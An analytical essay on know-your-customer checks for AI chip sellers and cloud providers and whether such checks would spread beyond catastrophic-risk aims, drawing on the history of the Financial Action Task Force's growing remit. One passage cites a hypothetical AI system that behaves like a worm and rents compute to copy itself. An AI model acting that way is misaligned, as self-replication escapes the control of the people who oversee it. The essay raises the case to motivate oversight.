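# Would customer checks on AI chips and cloud computing spread beyond catastrophic risk?

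## What customer checks on computing power are

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require a business to identify its customers, verify that they are who they claim to be, and keep records of these checks. The best-known KYC rules apply to banks, and governments wrote them to catch money launderers. In the 2020s researchers and officials have proposed similar duties, known as compute KYC, for the companies that supply the computing power behind artificial intelligence (AI): sellers of AI chips, data centre operators, and cloud providers, which rent out their machines over the internet. A leading argument for compute KYC is that a highly capable AI system could do harm on a very large scale, so governments should know who could build one. Whether governments that adopt checks for that reason would later use them for other purposes is an open question, and depends a good deal on what the checks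 consist of.

### Why computing power is a point of control

In this field, compute means the processing power that specialised chips supply for training and running AI models. During training, a model learns from a large body of data. Inference is running the finished model, for instance to answer a user's question. Engineers measure both in operations, each a single addition or multiplication.

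Training the most advanced models takes an enormous number of operations. In *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a comment to the US Department of Commerce, the AI policy researchers Heim and Egan (2023) calculated that a training run of 10²⁶ operations would need at least 48,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, running for 60 days at 40 per cent of their top speed. At their assumed price of $5 an hour per chip, the run would cost about $350 million.

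A developer cannot easily scatter those chips around the world, because each one handles part of the calculation and must constantly exchange results with the others over very fast links. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) said the technology of the time required the chips to be in one place. Few developers can afford a facility like that, so many rent from the small number of companies that can, such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

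Compute is easier to police than the other ingredients of AI. An inspector can find a large data centre, its owner can refuse a customer, and anyone with the billing records can see how much each customer used. Data and algorithms are much harder to restrict because anyone with a copy can make another. Egan and Heim (2023) argue in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that cloud access is also easier to control than chip sales. A seller who ships a chip abroad loses control over who uses it next, whereas a cloud provider can cut a customer off at any moment.

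The argument's main limit, which Egan and Heim conceded, is that a check on very large customers would miss some specialised models that need little compute but already raise concerns about biological and chemical weapons. *Beyond Training* (2026) summarises a newer objection from Alexander, that once capable models are free to download, people can run them in so many places that control through a few cloud companies becomes partly obsolete.

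### How a bank checks a customer

When a firm that imports machine parts applies for an account at an American bank, the bank records its legal name, address and tax number and checks them against documents and public registers. It then looks for the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls the firm. If a second company holds the shares, the bank has to find out who owns or controls that company, and so on until it reaches individual people. The US Treasury definition that Egan and Heim borrow covers anyone who exercises substantial control over a company, or who owns or controls at least 25 per cent of it.

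The bank also rates the customer's risk and investigates further if it is high, sometimes commissioning an intelligence report on the owners. Once the account is open, the bank monitors the payments. If the importer of machine parts starts to receive large sums from jewellers, the bank reports its suspicion to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, the Treasury bureau that collects such reports and enforces the rules. The bank keeps records throughout so that investigators can later work out who was behind a payment. In the United States these duties come from the Bank Secrecy Act and the USA PATRIOT Act, while the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets the international standards.

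Egan and Heim took some warnings from this history. Banks must report transactions above $10,000 in a day, and customers responded by splitting large sums into small ones. This is called structuring, and US law now treats it as a crime in itself. From 1972 to 1985 regulators did not enforce the reporting duty and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply only after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston. The checks are also expensive. One estimate put the cost of financial-crime compliance at US institutions at $40.7 billion for 2022.

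### The 2023 proposal for cloud providers

Microsoft had already called for customer checks in AI when Egan and Heim published their paper in October 2023. But Egan and Heim turned the idea into a design, and later work on compute governance usually starts from their design.

The duty would fall on compute providers. These would mostly be cloud companies, though Egan and Heim allowed for including chip sellers and technology firms that train models on their own machines. Only customers above a threshold would face the full check. Egan and Heim suggested setting this at the amount of compute used for leading models of the day, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, which only a handful of models had then reached. The provider would add up each customer's chip hours, as it already does for billing, and convert the total into operations. It would get a warning when a customer reached 50 per cent of the threshold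 and another at 80 per cent. A customer who reached the threshold without having passed the check would lose access.

Two months later, in their comment to the Commerce Department, Heim and Egan backed a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, taken from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 on AI, which President Trump has since revoked. They favoured this threshold because it excluded every existing model but would cover the next generation. They wanted it to change over time, since better algorithms might justify lowering it and better defences in society might justify raising it. To give officials some view of activity below the threshold, they also proposed that providers tell the department every six months how much compute they had contracted to each region of the world. Officials could then spot a surge that might point to structuring.

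The file on an above-threshold customer would look much like a bank's. It would hold:

- the company's name, proof of incorporation, legal status, registered office and tax number, with lists of its directors, senior managers and board members
- for key personnel and every beneficial owner, the full name and any aliases, date and place of birth, nationality, home address and government identification number
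- a general statement of what the customer wants the compute for, and details of anyone to whom it sublets
- signs that actual use departs from that statement, such as a pattern that looks like training when the customer had declared inference
- a record of each decision to provide or deny above-threshold compute.

Most of this would stay with the provider. The government would receive reports on customers who fit a "high-risk" profile that it had defined. Egan and Heim suggested possible markers, including a place on a US sanctions or export-control list, directors or owners with ties to a country of concern, internet addresses in such a country, funding of unclear origin, and a request for far more compute than the leading models of the day had needed. Only the last bears directly on how powerful a model the customer might build. Most of the rest concern who the customer is and where it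 comes from, which suits export control at least as well as the prevention of disasters. A new unit in the Commerce Department would run the scheme and could order a provider to pause or stop service to a customer that had broken the rules.

Egan and Heim's central claim about privacy is that a provider would never need to look at a customer's code or data, because chip hours, the type of cluster and the way its chips connect would be enough for it to start asking questions. They admitted that, under this limit, a provider can collect a statement of purpose but can hardly verify it. Customers could also avoid notice by spreading their work over several companies, a weakness that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still lists. To catch them, Egan and Heim proposed that providers compare customer lists by private set intersection, a cryptographic method that reveals only the names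 two lists have in common.

The claim is sound for the customer's work, but it doesn't cover the customer's people. Home addresses, birth dates and identity numbers are personal data by any definition. Heim and colleagues answer that the customers are a few large corporations, and that laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation put fewer limits on data about companies than on data about individuals. That answer works only while the threshold for checks is high enough to include few customers. Files on a dozen customers might describe a few hundred executives and owners, but files on a hundred thousand would contain personal data on much of the software industry. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) cites the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, for the view that KYC for cloud providers is incompatible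 with privacy rules.

Inference raises a harder problem, which Egan and Heim set aside, though they noted that overseeing it might become a policy tool later. *Beyond Training* explains that monitoring a model's use query by query means monitoring its users, which counting chip hours during training does not. Some later proposals ask for more than billing data. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that cloud providers log all access and usage patterns and tie them to unique user identities.

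### Four roles for cloud providers

In March 2024, Heim, Egan and six co-authors included customer checks in a larger scheme that gave compute providers four roles. They argued that providers could act as intermediaries between governments and AI developers, much as banks do between governments and people who move money.

As securers, providers would protect models and data against theft, with locks and guards as well as software. As record keepers, they would keep information about customers and how they used the machines, so that regulators could follow the growth of AI and trace responsibility after an accident. As verifiers, they would check a customer's identity and test whether its activity matched what it had declared. As enforcers, they would slow or cut off service to a customer who broke the rules. KYC in the strict sense falls under record keeping and verification. Heim and colleagues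 treated reporting to government as separate from the four roles. They thought that in many cases a provider should hold the information and release it only when existing law required it to.

Cloud companies already collect much of the information that customer checks would need. Heim and colleagues drew on privacy policies and interviews with six providers, and found that cloud companies commonly hold names, billing addresses, card details, IP addresses and device identifiers, along with chip hours, power consumption and network traffic. They do not normally see code or training data. They can easily shut off an account, but they cannot pick out one dangerous model among a customer's programs without inspecting them.

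Technical traces can distinguish training from other work, up to a point. In one experiment that Heim and colleagues cite, software trained on more than 3,000 recorded jobs could tell ten types of AI model apart with 95 per cent accuracy. They doubted that this result would hold in commercial data centres, where hardware and software vary more, and noted that even a 5 per cent error rate may be too high if a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

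Executive Order 14110, the law at the time, dealt with foreign customers. Heim and colleagues suggested also checking the identity of domestic developers of the most advanced models, since the danger could arise at home. They acknowledged that lawmakers must weigh new reporting duties against the potential for misuse and government overreach.

### A test for widening

A customer check has a catastrophic-risk purpose if it aims to prevent mass-casualty or comparably large harm from advanced AI. For example, a model could enable people without expert training to design a biological weapon. Egan and Heim mention another example in a footnote, an AI system that behaves like a computer worm and tries to rent more compute to copy itself. A provider would hinder such a system by requiring a legitimate legal entity behind every large account.

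A scheme with such a purpose widens if it serves more purposes, covers more customers, collects more information, or lets more people or agencies use that information. Any of these can happen without the others. For example, a law might require cloud providers to check every customer above 10²⁶ operations, solely to prevent AI-assisted biological attacks, and let one office in the commerce ministry read the files. If parliament later gave the health ministry's biosecurity unit access to the same files for the same purpose, another agency could use the information, but the customers covered and the information collected would stay the same. If the health ministry also searched the files for companies that were behind on their medical-device fees, the scheme's purposes would widen too.

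Customer checks can also expand without anyone deciding to expand them. Egan and Heim expected the compute that developers use for training to double every six to twelve months. At that rate, a fixed threshold would cover more customers each year. This counts as widening in customers, even though the text of the law stays the same.

The word implies neither approval nor disapproval. It applies when a legislature holds hearings, adds a purpose by open vote and writes safeguards to go with it. It also applies when an agency starts using the files in a way that the law never allowed and the customers never heard about. Condemning one and defending the other requires further reasons, about legal authority, benefit and harm.

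How far the checks seem to spread also depends on the starting point. Egan and Heim had aims beyond preventing catastrophe from the start. They wanted to close a gap in export controls on China, their list of dangers included automated cyber attacks, deepfakes and electoral interference, and they called the scheme "a flexible foundation to ensure oversight of an increasingly sensitive set of technologies". Heim and colleagues also listed data on the environmental impact of computing among the things that record keeping could supply. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the US rule in force since 19 November 2026 rests on national security and foreign policy. Someone who starts from any of these will find less widening than someone who starts from a law whose only stated aim is to prevent mass-casualty harm. The question of whether checks would spread beyond catastrophic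 risk assumes a law of that narrower kind, which so far has mostly been argued for rather than enacted.

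## How the Financial Action Task Force's remit grew

Banks' customer checks began with a narrow aim. In 1989 governments set up FATF to help keep drug money out of the banks. FATF's later documents show when each further aim was added and, in most cases, who agreed to it.

FATF is not based on a treaty and cannot make law. It writes recommendations, governments turn them into national law, and banks apply that law to their customers. The pressure to comply comes from members reviewing one another's rules and from FATF publishing lists of countries that fall short. A change that officials agree on in Paris can therefore affect what banks ask new customers almost anywhere in the world some years later.

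### Drug money, then other crimes

The G7 leaders created FATF at their Paris summit in July 1989. FATF's anniversary history, *Financial Action Task Force* (2019), gives the trade in cocaine and heroin as the reason, and cites a United Nations estimate that drug traffickers took in $300 billion worldwide in 1987. De Vido (2015), in a legal commentary on the *Financial Action Task Force Mandate (2012-2020)*, quotes the founding text, a single short paragraph, as asking the new body to assess existing cooperation against money laundering through banks. The words she quotes cover money laundering in general, but they were tied to drugs by their place in a passage on drug issues in the summit declaration.

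The Task Force's sixteen members (the summit participants, including the European Commission, and eight other countries) agreed on the Forty Recommendations in 1990. The recommendations were that countries should make laundering drug money a crime, and that banks should identify their customers and keep records. By 1993 nearly all the members had made laundering drug money a crime.

The remit first grew in 1996. A notice from the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), *FATF Updates Anti-Money Laundering Standards*, lists the main changes. Money laundering now covered the proceeds of serious crimes beyond drug trafficking, banks had to report suspicious transactions, and some non-financial businesses came under the rules. Recommendation 4 in FATF's *The Forty Recommendations of the Financial Action Task Force on Money Laundering* left each country to decide which serious crimes to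 include as predicate offences, the legal term for crimes that produce the laundered money.

FATF's members made this change in a planned review of their own rules, not in response to an attack or scandal, and issued it as a new edition of the Recommendations. They kept the existing identity checks and records. A bank that already knew who owned an account did not need to ask the owner anything more to look for extortion instead of cocaine dealing. The main addition was compulsory reporting of suspicions. This partly brought FATF's rules into line with its members' own, since FATF counted 19 members that already required such reports in 1994.

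### Terrorism, weapons and tax

The attacks of 11 September 2001 prompted the next expansion. LatestLaws' *Financial Action Task Force (FATF)*, a legal website's profile of the body, dates the addition of terrorist financing to October 2001, within about seven weeks of the attacks. FATF's history puts the new standards "a few months" after them. One passage of that history says FATF took immediate action and its new standards expanded its mandate, while another says the international community gave FATF the task. The expansion came nearly three years before the mandate that ministers had approved in 1998 was due to end.

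FATF issued eight Special Recommendations on terrorist financing, separate from its original Forty. It reused customer identification, record keeping and reports of suspicious activity, and asked countries to make terrorist financing a crime and to freeze terrorists' assets. It also extended the rules to informal money-transfer services and required wire transfers to include the sender's details. In 2003 FATF revised the original Forty to cover terrorist financing as well as money laundering. It also strengthened the duty to identify a customer's beneficial owner, and extended customer checks to businesses such as casinos, estate agents and law firms.

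In 2012 FATF added to its remit the financing of proliferation, meaning the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. In its history, FATF identifies Iran and North Korea as the source of the threat. FATF's researchers studied the problem first, guidance followed, and then the members wrote it into the Recommendations of FATF (2012), adopted on 15 February. Ministers approved a new mandate on 20 April. The main new duty was to apply the financial sanctions that the UN Security Council orders against named people and companies, which a bank can do only if it knows who its customers are.

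In the same revision, FATF added tax crimes to its list of predicate offences, so that hiding the proceeds of serious tax evasion became money laundering. It didn't need a new mandate to do this. There was already a precedent in the US, where the Bank Secrecy Act had named tax investigations among its purposes in 1970. FATF also gave corruption more attention in 2012, and later worked with the Global Forum on Transparency and Exchange of Information for Tax Purposes to make data on beneficial owners easier to obtain.

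The table scores these steps, and a 2018 amendment on virtual assets such as bitcoin, on the four ways a scheme can widen. It covers what FATF asked countries to do, though national laws followed those requests unevenly.

| Step | Purposes | Customers covered | Information collected | Who may use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990, Forty Recommendations (starting point) | Drug money | Customers of banks and other financial firms | Identity and transaction records | Investigators of drug money |
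| 1996 revision | Wider: other serious crimes | Wider: some non-financial businesses | Wider: compulsory suspicion reports | Wider: investigators of those crimes |
| 2001, Special Recommendations | Wider: terrorist financing | Slightly wider: informal money-transfer services | Slightly wider: sender's details on wire transfers | Wider: counter-terrorism investigators |
| 2003 revision | Unchanged | Wider: clients of casinos, estate agents, law firms | Wider: stronger checks on beneficial owners | Unchanged |
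| 2012 revision | Wider: proliferation financing, tax crimes | Almost unchanged | Almost unchanged | Wider: sanctions and tax-crime investigators |
| 2018 amendment | Unchanged | Wider: users of virtual-asset exchanges | Unchanged | Unchanged |

The purposes of customer checks and the range of people using the information both widened in 1996, 2001 and 2012. The range of customers checked and the information collected about them did not always grow with the purposes. Both grew in 2003 without a new purpose, while in 2012 two new purposes were added with hardly any new information. By then, customer files already held what the new users wanted.

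### One file, several uses

In the earlier example, the bank questioned the importer of machine parts only once, but the resulting file can serve three kinds of investigation. An investigator of drug money looks for payments that the trade in machine parts can't explain. A tax investigator compares the same payments with the firm's declared profits. Someone tracing a weapons programme checks what the firm buys, who receives the goods and whether an owner is on a sanctions list.

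FATF writes in its history that work against proliferation financing relies on "the same range of measures" as work against laundering and terrorist financing. In one of its cases, front companies hid Bank Melli's 40 per cent stake in a 36-storey office tower on Fifth Avenue in Manhattan, worth more than $500 million. The United States had sanctioned the bank for serving Iran's nuclear and missile programmes. Investigators of drug money also look for the owners behind front companies.

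The file is less suited to terrorist financing. Banks ask where money came from because launderers want dirty money to look clean. Terrorists' money often comes from a legal source, such as a salary or a gift to a charity, and the crime lies in where it is going. The sums are also small. FATF puts the cost of planning the September 2001 attacks at about $500,000, one 600,000th of the drug proceeds that had alarmed the G7, so a monitoring system that looks for large, unexplained flows would have had little to find.

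Customer records help against terrorism mostly by providing names and links between accounts. After attacks in London in 2017, banks offered to help the country's financial intelligence unit (the agency that receives reports of suspicious activity). The payment and spending records let investigators confirm who had organised the attack. That is a real benefit, though it came after people had died. FATF also credits its standards with preventing attacks, and cites four people whom a Swedish court convicted in 2019 of sending money to Islamic State. The convictions show that investigators could trace the money, but it is harder to know whether they stopped an attack. FATF concedes that many countries have struggled to prosecute terrorist financing at all.

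So the new purpose did not have to match the old one closely, as long as the file contained useful information that nobody had to collect again. The file that Egan and Heim proposed for large cloud customers could be reused in the same way, since it resembles a bank's.

### The expiry dates

For its first three decades, FATF was a temporary body that continued only if its ministers decided to extend it. De Vido lists five terms: 1989–1994, 1994–1999, 1999–2004, 2004–2012 and 2012–2020. An expiry date is supposed to make a body's supporters argue for it again. FATF's supporters did so each time, and FATF itself wrote much of their case.

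During 1997 and 1998, for example, FATF reviewed its future mission and drew up a plan for 1999 to 2004, which ministers endorsed on 28 April 1998. So when ministers decided whether FATF should continue, they were also considering its plan for what it would do next.

The most telling renewal came in 2004. FATF's mandate was due to expire that August, and on 14 May ministers renewed it for eight years, a length that the Congressional Research Service (2005) called unprecedented. According to BFSB's *FATF Renews Mandate*, a notice from the Bahamas Financial Services Board, FATF attributed the longer term to the widening of its remit in 2001 and the need for stability. FATF's annual report for that year referred to "the obvious need to deepen and expand" the international effort. The approaching expiry did not lead ministers to ask whether terrorist financing belonged with FATF, and its addition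 to the remit became a reason to set the next expiry date further away.

Ministers replaced that mandate in April 2012, eight months before it expired, with one valid until 31 December 2020. The new mandate called for a mid-term review to check that FATF's work still matched its aims. The ministers' declaration, included in FATF's *Ministers renew the mandate of the Financial Action Task Force until 2020*, named proliferation financing as an example of the new threats that can emerge.

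A speech to ministers, which FATF published, argued that FATF had become a continuing commitment and should have an open-ended mandate. Ministers agreed on 12 April 2019, twenty months before its last fixed-term mandate was due to expire. In its announcement, FATF (2019) explained that money laundering, terrorist financing and proliferation financing were enduring concerns. That is hard to dispute, but it was also true of drug money in 1989, when the G7 chose to make FATF temporary.

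A ministerial meeting every two years replaced the expiry date. The speech had proposed one every four years, so ministers asked for more contact than FATF's side had offered. Ministers can still amend the mandate or end it, but FATF now continues if they do nothing, whereas before 2020 it would have lapsed. The change may have been smaller in practice than on paper. De Vido had remarked in 2015 that FATF already worked as a permanent body, though it was temporary in name, and by 2019 its secretariat had grown from three full-time staff to fifty.

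### What "other threats" permits

FATF's current *Mandate of the Financial Action Task Force* (2019) lists only money laundering and the financing of terrorism and proliferation in its objectives. This is narrower than the 2012 version, which also included "other related threats to the integrity of the international financial system". However, FATF now aims to protect "the broader economy" as well as the financial system.

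Under the mandate's open-ended list of tasks, FATF is to identify and analyse "money laundering, terrorist financing and other threats to the integrity of the financial system". It is also to respond to "significant new and emerging threats and risks", whereas the 2012 text covered only significant new threats. The response must fit needs that the international community has identified, and the mandate's examples of who may identify them are the UN Security Council, the G20 "and the FATF itself". FATF can therefore find a threat, declare a need and respond to it without waiting for an outside request. The final item lets it take on any new task that its members agree to.

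FATF can take on a new task only if it falls within the framework of the mandate, FATF has something particular to add, and the work does not duplicate what others are doing. The Plenary, the meeting of all members, decides by consensus, so a determined objector can block a proposal. It is unclear whether FATF could write a full standard on a fourth threat. Its standard-setting task covers only money laundering, terrorist financing and proliferation financing, but a later paragraph of the mandate also commits members to developing standards against "other threats". On a cautious reading, FATF may study a new threat and issue guidance on it at once, but ministers should amend the mandate before it writes rules that sound binding, though the text does not plainly require them to.

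In practice, FATF seldom needs the "other threats" clause. According to its history, "When there is crime, there will be money laundering", and almost any profitable crime can come within its remit through the list of predicate offences. Fraud, tax evasion and illegal logging all produce proceeds that somebody has to hide. Harms that people fund with clean money are harder to cover. Terrorism was one, and so is a weapons programme that a government funds from its budget, which is why both needed a purpose of their own. A foreign disinformation campaign funded with lawfully earned money would be another. If FATF ever took that up, it would probably rely on the "other threats" clause, and it would have to argue that the campaign endangered the financial system and not just an election.

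### Criminals adapt

FATF usually defends its growth by arguing that criminals change their methods, so the rules have to follow. The introduction to FATF's *The 40 Recommendations* (2003) begins, "Money laundering methods and techniques change in response to developing counter-measures." When banks check their customers carefully, launderers turn to casinos, shell companies and lawyers, and more recently to virtual assets. Rules that applied only to banks would not have covered a $2.3 million case in April 2019, in which, FATF notes, New York State won its first convictions for laundering drug money mainly through virtual assets.

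This is a good argument for the 2003 and 2018 changes, which extended the rules to new kinds of business without changing their purposes. It doesn't justify adding terrorist financing in 2001 or proliferation financing in 2012, because neither al-Qaeda's attacks nor North Korea's weapons programme was a response to tighter financial checks. The argument for those additions is that governments faced a grave danger, the tools already existed, and building separate ones would have wasted time. That is also reasonable, but it sets no limit on further expansion, because a record of who paid whom is of some use against nearly any activity that costs money.

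Critics can also ask who could have refused. De Vido accepts that informal bodies like FATF are effective, but finds that they lack transparency and accountability. She notes that the ministers FATF answers to had never rejected a document it adopted. The ministers may still have been paying attention, since the officials in the Plenary work for the same governments and would be unlikely to agree to a text they expected their ministers to refuse. Parliaments are in a weaker position. The 2012 mandate creates no legal rights or obligations, so a parliament can formally ignore the Recommendations, but a country that does so risks being put on FATF's public list. By the time legislators vote, officials from dozens of countries have settled the substance.

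FATF's results give critics more evidence. Of the countries assessed by 2019, FATF rated 44 per cent as having low effectiveness in stopping the misuse of companies and trusts, and 46 per cent as moderate. None reached the top rating. FATF also reported that in an earlier round many countries had done little more than pass the required laws, and that in some of them supervisors did not check whether banks identified owners or reported suspicions. FATF had taken on two further purposes and a longer list of crimes while the basic check on ownership still worked badly in most places.

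On the other side, FATF points out that Spain secured eight times as many money-laundering convictions in 2015 as in 2002. Belgium set up a special unit against value-added tax fraud, and the annual cost of the fraud fell from €1.1 billion in 2001 to €18.5 million, though the unit may deserve more of the credit than the customer checks do. Nobody seems to have a usable measure of laundering as a whole. In 1998 the head of the International Monetary Fund told FATF that laundering amounted to between 2 and 5 per cent of the world's output. FATF's announcement of the 2012 revision, which Finextra carried, gave the same range for laundering and the crimes behind it. Because the estimate didn't change in fourteen years, it can't be used to judge whether the checks work.

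To avoid penalties, some banks drop whole classes of customer rather than assess them one by one, a practice known as de-risking. FATF says that this has cut off non-profit organisations in particular, and that it pushes people towards unregulated services, where their payments are harder to monitor. FATF opposes the practice and tells banks to match their checks to the risk, but each new purpose for the checks gives a cautious bank another reason to close an account.

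### The remit in 2026

FATF's formal remit in 2026 is the same as in 2019: money laundering, terrorist financing, proliferation financing and "other threats". But the *Ministerial Declarations* page on its website lists corruption, virtual assets and environmental crime alongside the three main subjects.

The largest current push is against fraud. FATF's members agreed new priorities for 2026 to 2028 at a meeting in Mexico City in February. Asianet Newsable's *FATF plenary in Mexico City declares war on global fraud epidemic* puts the losses under discussion at $1 trillion. Ministers took up the subject on 17 April, and FATF's *Ministerial Declaration of the Financial Action Task Force* (2026) commits them to using the full set of tools against fraud, including scam centres and the misuse of artificial intelligence. They didn't need to add a purpose to FATF's remit, because fraud produces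 proceeds and was already a predicate offence for money laundering.

FATF's practical work can still widen what banks collect and whom they share it with. After its June plenary, FATF (2026) reported that it was consulting on guidance for a stricter standard on the information that must accompany cross-border payments. The guidance is aimed particularly at fraud. One aim of the British presidency, which began on 1 July and lasts two years, is information sharing between banks and governments. FATF also approved a study of how terrorists raise money through social media, messaging and streaming services, with recommendations for more engagement with the companies that run them.

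In June, however, FATF narrowed Recommendation 6, which deals with sanctions against terrorists, so that the sanctions would not block money and goods for humanitarian aid. The exemption copies one that the UN Security Council had already put in its resolutions.

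## Why identification schemes widen, and whether computing is similar

Most of the causes that widened FATF's remit have little to do with money. Any scheme that makes businesses identify their customers produces records that other people can use, needs officials to run it, and makes firms afraid of breaking its rules. Compute KYC would do the same. But the market for computing power differs from banking in important ways, and governments have sometimes removed checks even in finance.

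### What makes a scheme grow

Much of the expense of a customer check is in setting it up. The government has to write definitions, open an office and build a secure database, while businesses rewrite contracts and buy software. After that, adding a second purpose may require only a new line in a list and a login for another agency. Officials can often justify that small addition for a minor aim that could never have justified building the whole system.

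Egan and Heim use similar reasoning to support their own proposal. They argue that because the US government has to consider how to keep advanced computing from hostile militaries anyway, it should look for measures that also address broader safety and security risks. They add that cloud providers could serve as a checkpoint for future AI regulations, and that officials could use the scheme to check whether leading developers kept their voluntary safety promises. Using one scheme for several purposes is sensible, but it means the proposal already includes plans to widen the scheme.

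A second cause is that identity records are useful for almost any purpose. American states collect voters' details to run elections. Berg (2026), in *DOJ Loses Bid To Revive Voter Roll Checks Ahead Of Election*, reports that the US Department of Justice adopted a policy of gathering those records, unredacted, to compare them with immigration databases. A federal judge struck the policy down, and in November 2026 refused to suspend her order during the government's appeal. The technical records in a cloud customer's file, such as chip hours and cluster layout, are harder to reuse in this way, because they are useful to someone looking for a large AI model but would be of little help to an immigration officer.

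Emergencies give officials a reason to widen a scheme, as the attacks of September 2001 did for FATF. Officials need to act within weeks, and an existing scheme is ready to use. Lawmakers may sincerely regard what they then approve as exceptional, but their assurances do not bind later lawmakers. Verfassungsblog's *Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks* (2022) quotes a committee on terrorism that thought it "hardly thinkable" to extend a terrorism law's surveillance powers to serious crime in general.

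Officials can also extend many rules without asking the legislature, though a court may stop them. Bisnow's *Judge Blocks Treasury Rule Requiring Disclosure Of All-Cash Real Estate Buyers* describes how the US Treasury's FinCEN began in 2016 with home purchases above $300,000 in high-risk areas such as Manhattan and Miami. In 2024 it issued a nationwide rule with no minimum price, which would have covered more than 800,000 transactions. FinCEN believed the Bank Secrecy Act already gave it the power to do this, but a Texas court disagreed and threw out the whole rule on 19 March 2026, according to *How Courts Are Clashing Over FinCEN Real Estate Rule* (Vetri and Stapp, 2026).

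Businesses also widen identification schemes because they fear penalties. An unnecessary question may annoy a customer, but a cloud provider that asks too few may be fined if the customer turns out to be a front for a sanctioned laboratory. Its lawyers therefore have good reason to advise asking more than the rule requires. The jump in American banks' reports after the Bank of Boston's penalty only partly fits this account, because those banks were starting to do what the law already required.

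Finally, a scheme gains new supporters once it exists. In November 2026 two county prosecutors, from Minnesota and Arizona, sued to save a federal register of company owners that Congress had created to combat money laundering and illicit finance. CBS News' *Musk said he'd "look into" a corporate disclosure law* reports that the prosecutors want to use it in cases of wage theft and organised retail theft as well as cartel money. They also argue that investigators can't know in advance which companies will matter, so the government should collect the information before anyone needs it. That may be true, but the same argument supports collecting information on everyone, for any purpose.

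### When widening is function creep

Scholars of surveillance and data law use the term "function creep" for one kind of widening. In *The concept of function creep*, Koops (2021) noted that hundreds of publications used the term each year but none had analysed the concept. He defined it as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper activity". By this definition, the system must become a different kind of system, through steps that do not look like a transformation, and doing more of the same is not enough. In a longer version of his abstract on the website The Living Library, Koops says that this qualitative change distinguishes function creep from innovation.

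Ordinary policy change can alter a scheme as much as function creep does, but people can see it happening. If a parliament debated giving copyright owners access to cloud customers' files and voted in favour, the scheme would widen, perhaps unwisely, but not through function creep. FATF's best-known expansion, to terrorist financing, is therefore a poor example of function creep, because FATF announced those standards as a new set and the reason was well known. The addition of tax crimes in 2012 is a closer example. FATF published the change, but as one more entry in a list of offences, and few bank customers would have realised that it gave their files a new use.

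Koops also notes that people almost always use the term as a criticism. They are claiming that a change that looks linear is not, and calling for a debate about it. To answer them, a defender would have to show more than that the latest step was small. They would have to show that the scheme still does the same kind of thing, or that someone with the authority to change it did so knowingly.

An essay published by the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the technology industry, objects to definitions like Koops's. It argues that they trace creep to a system's technical properties and treat it as an exception, when algorithmic systems are inherently able to take on new functions and are normally reused. It cites Bernal as saying that the risk exists wherever somebody holds data. That is a good reason not to rely on a promise that nobody will reuse a file, but it is less helpful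 for judging how often reuse will happen. A definition that counted all reuse as creep also could not distinguish a secret search from a change that a legislature had openly approved.

### An illustration of the costs

To illustrate the effect of sunk costs with invented figures, suppose that a separate identification scheme costs 100 to build and that adding a purpose to an existing scheme costs 5. Suppose also that a government values using customer checks for some further purpose at 20.

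| Choice | Value | Administrative cost | Political cost | Net result |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Build a separate scheme | 20 | 100 | 0 | −80 |
| Add the purpose to an existing scheme | 20 | 5 | 0 | +15 |
| Add it against organised opposition | 20 | 5 | 20 | −5 |

The government would not build a scheme for this purpose alone, but it adopts the purpose once the scheme exists, even though the purpose is no more valuable than before. It does so only if the political cost is below 15, so at 20 it still rejects the purpose. An emergency that cut the political cost from 20 to 10 would lead the government to adopt the purpose, even if the purpose's value stayed the same.

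The political cost is also how the government takes account of harm to customers whose records another agency can now search. The 5 leaves out that harm because it covers only what the government pays to add the purpose. If those customers can't complain effectively, sue or leave, the government may count the harm as zero.

People who expect a scheme to widen later have a reason to oppose it now, even if they agree with its original purpose. *The mechanisms of the slippery slope* (Volokh, 2003) has as its epigraph an old description of American colonists, who "augur misgovernment at a distance". A narrow compute scheme may face similar opponents, and a believable limit on later uses would then help its supporters get it passed.

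### Where computing resembles banking

Governments regulate both finance and computing through intermediaries, but computing has far fewer of them. A rule that FinCEN proposed in 2026 lists banks, casinos, money services businesses, securities brokers, mutual funds and insurance companies among the businesses that must run anti-money-laundering programmes in the United States. In computing, a government could put a new question to most of the largest cloud customers through a handful of companies. Those companies can afford better lobbyists than a small bank can, but it is less clear that they would use them to protect customer data they already hold.

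Computing providers' customer records would be as reusable as a bank's. Customers in both industries can also avoid scrutiny by working across borders. Egan and Heim pointed out in 2023 that Chinese organisations could rent the American chips they were not allowed to buy, with no formal oversight. In finance, FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision and Deadline Extension* (2025) cites a FATF study of hidden ownership in which most of the cases with shell companies included a foreign one. Officials tend to respond by looking past the direct customer. In February 2025 President Trump told the Treasury to evaluate whether banks should know their "customer's customer" in transactions related to Iran. Cloud regulators would have the same reason to ask about the clients of a company that rents chips and sublets them.

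### Where the comparison fails

Nearly all profitable crime leaves somebody with money to hide, but very little of it needs a large cluster of chips. A tax evader may never use AI, and a swindler who clones voices can run a trained model on modest hardware or pay for a subscription. If the threshold stayed near the level of the most advanced models, the customer records would mostly describe companies that the police could already name. Most investigators would have little use for them, so the value of 20 in the illustration might be 1 or 2.

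Parties that care about who trains large models, as export-control officials do and copyright owners might, have a reason to want the customer file. A threshold low enough to cover small accounts would give more agencies a reason to want it.

Computing also faces less international pressure. FATF assesses more than 200 jurisdictions, according to FinCEN, but no world body grades countries on how well they check the customers of cloud companies and chip sellers. One country could therefore widen or abandon its scheme without the rest having to follow. The nearest substitute is American control of the chip supply. Egan and Heim mention a suggestion by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, that the United States sell the most advanced chips only to buyers who accept minimum standards. If the United States added new purposes to its checks, it could then apply them in other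 countries as a condition of sale. But only one government would set that condition, and it could drop it after an election.

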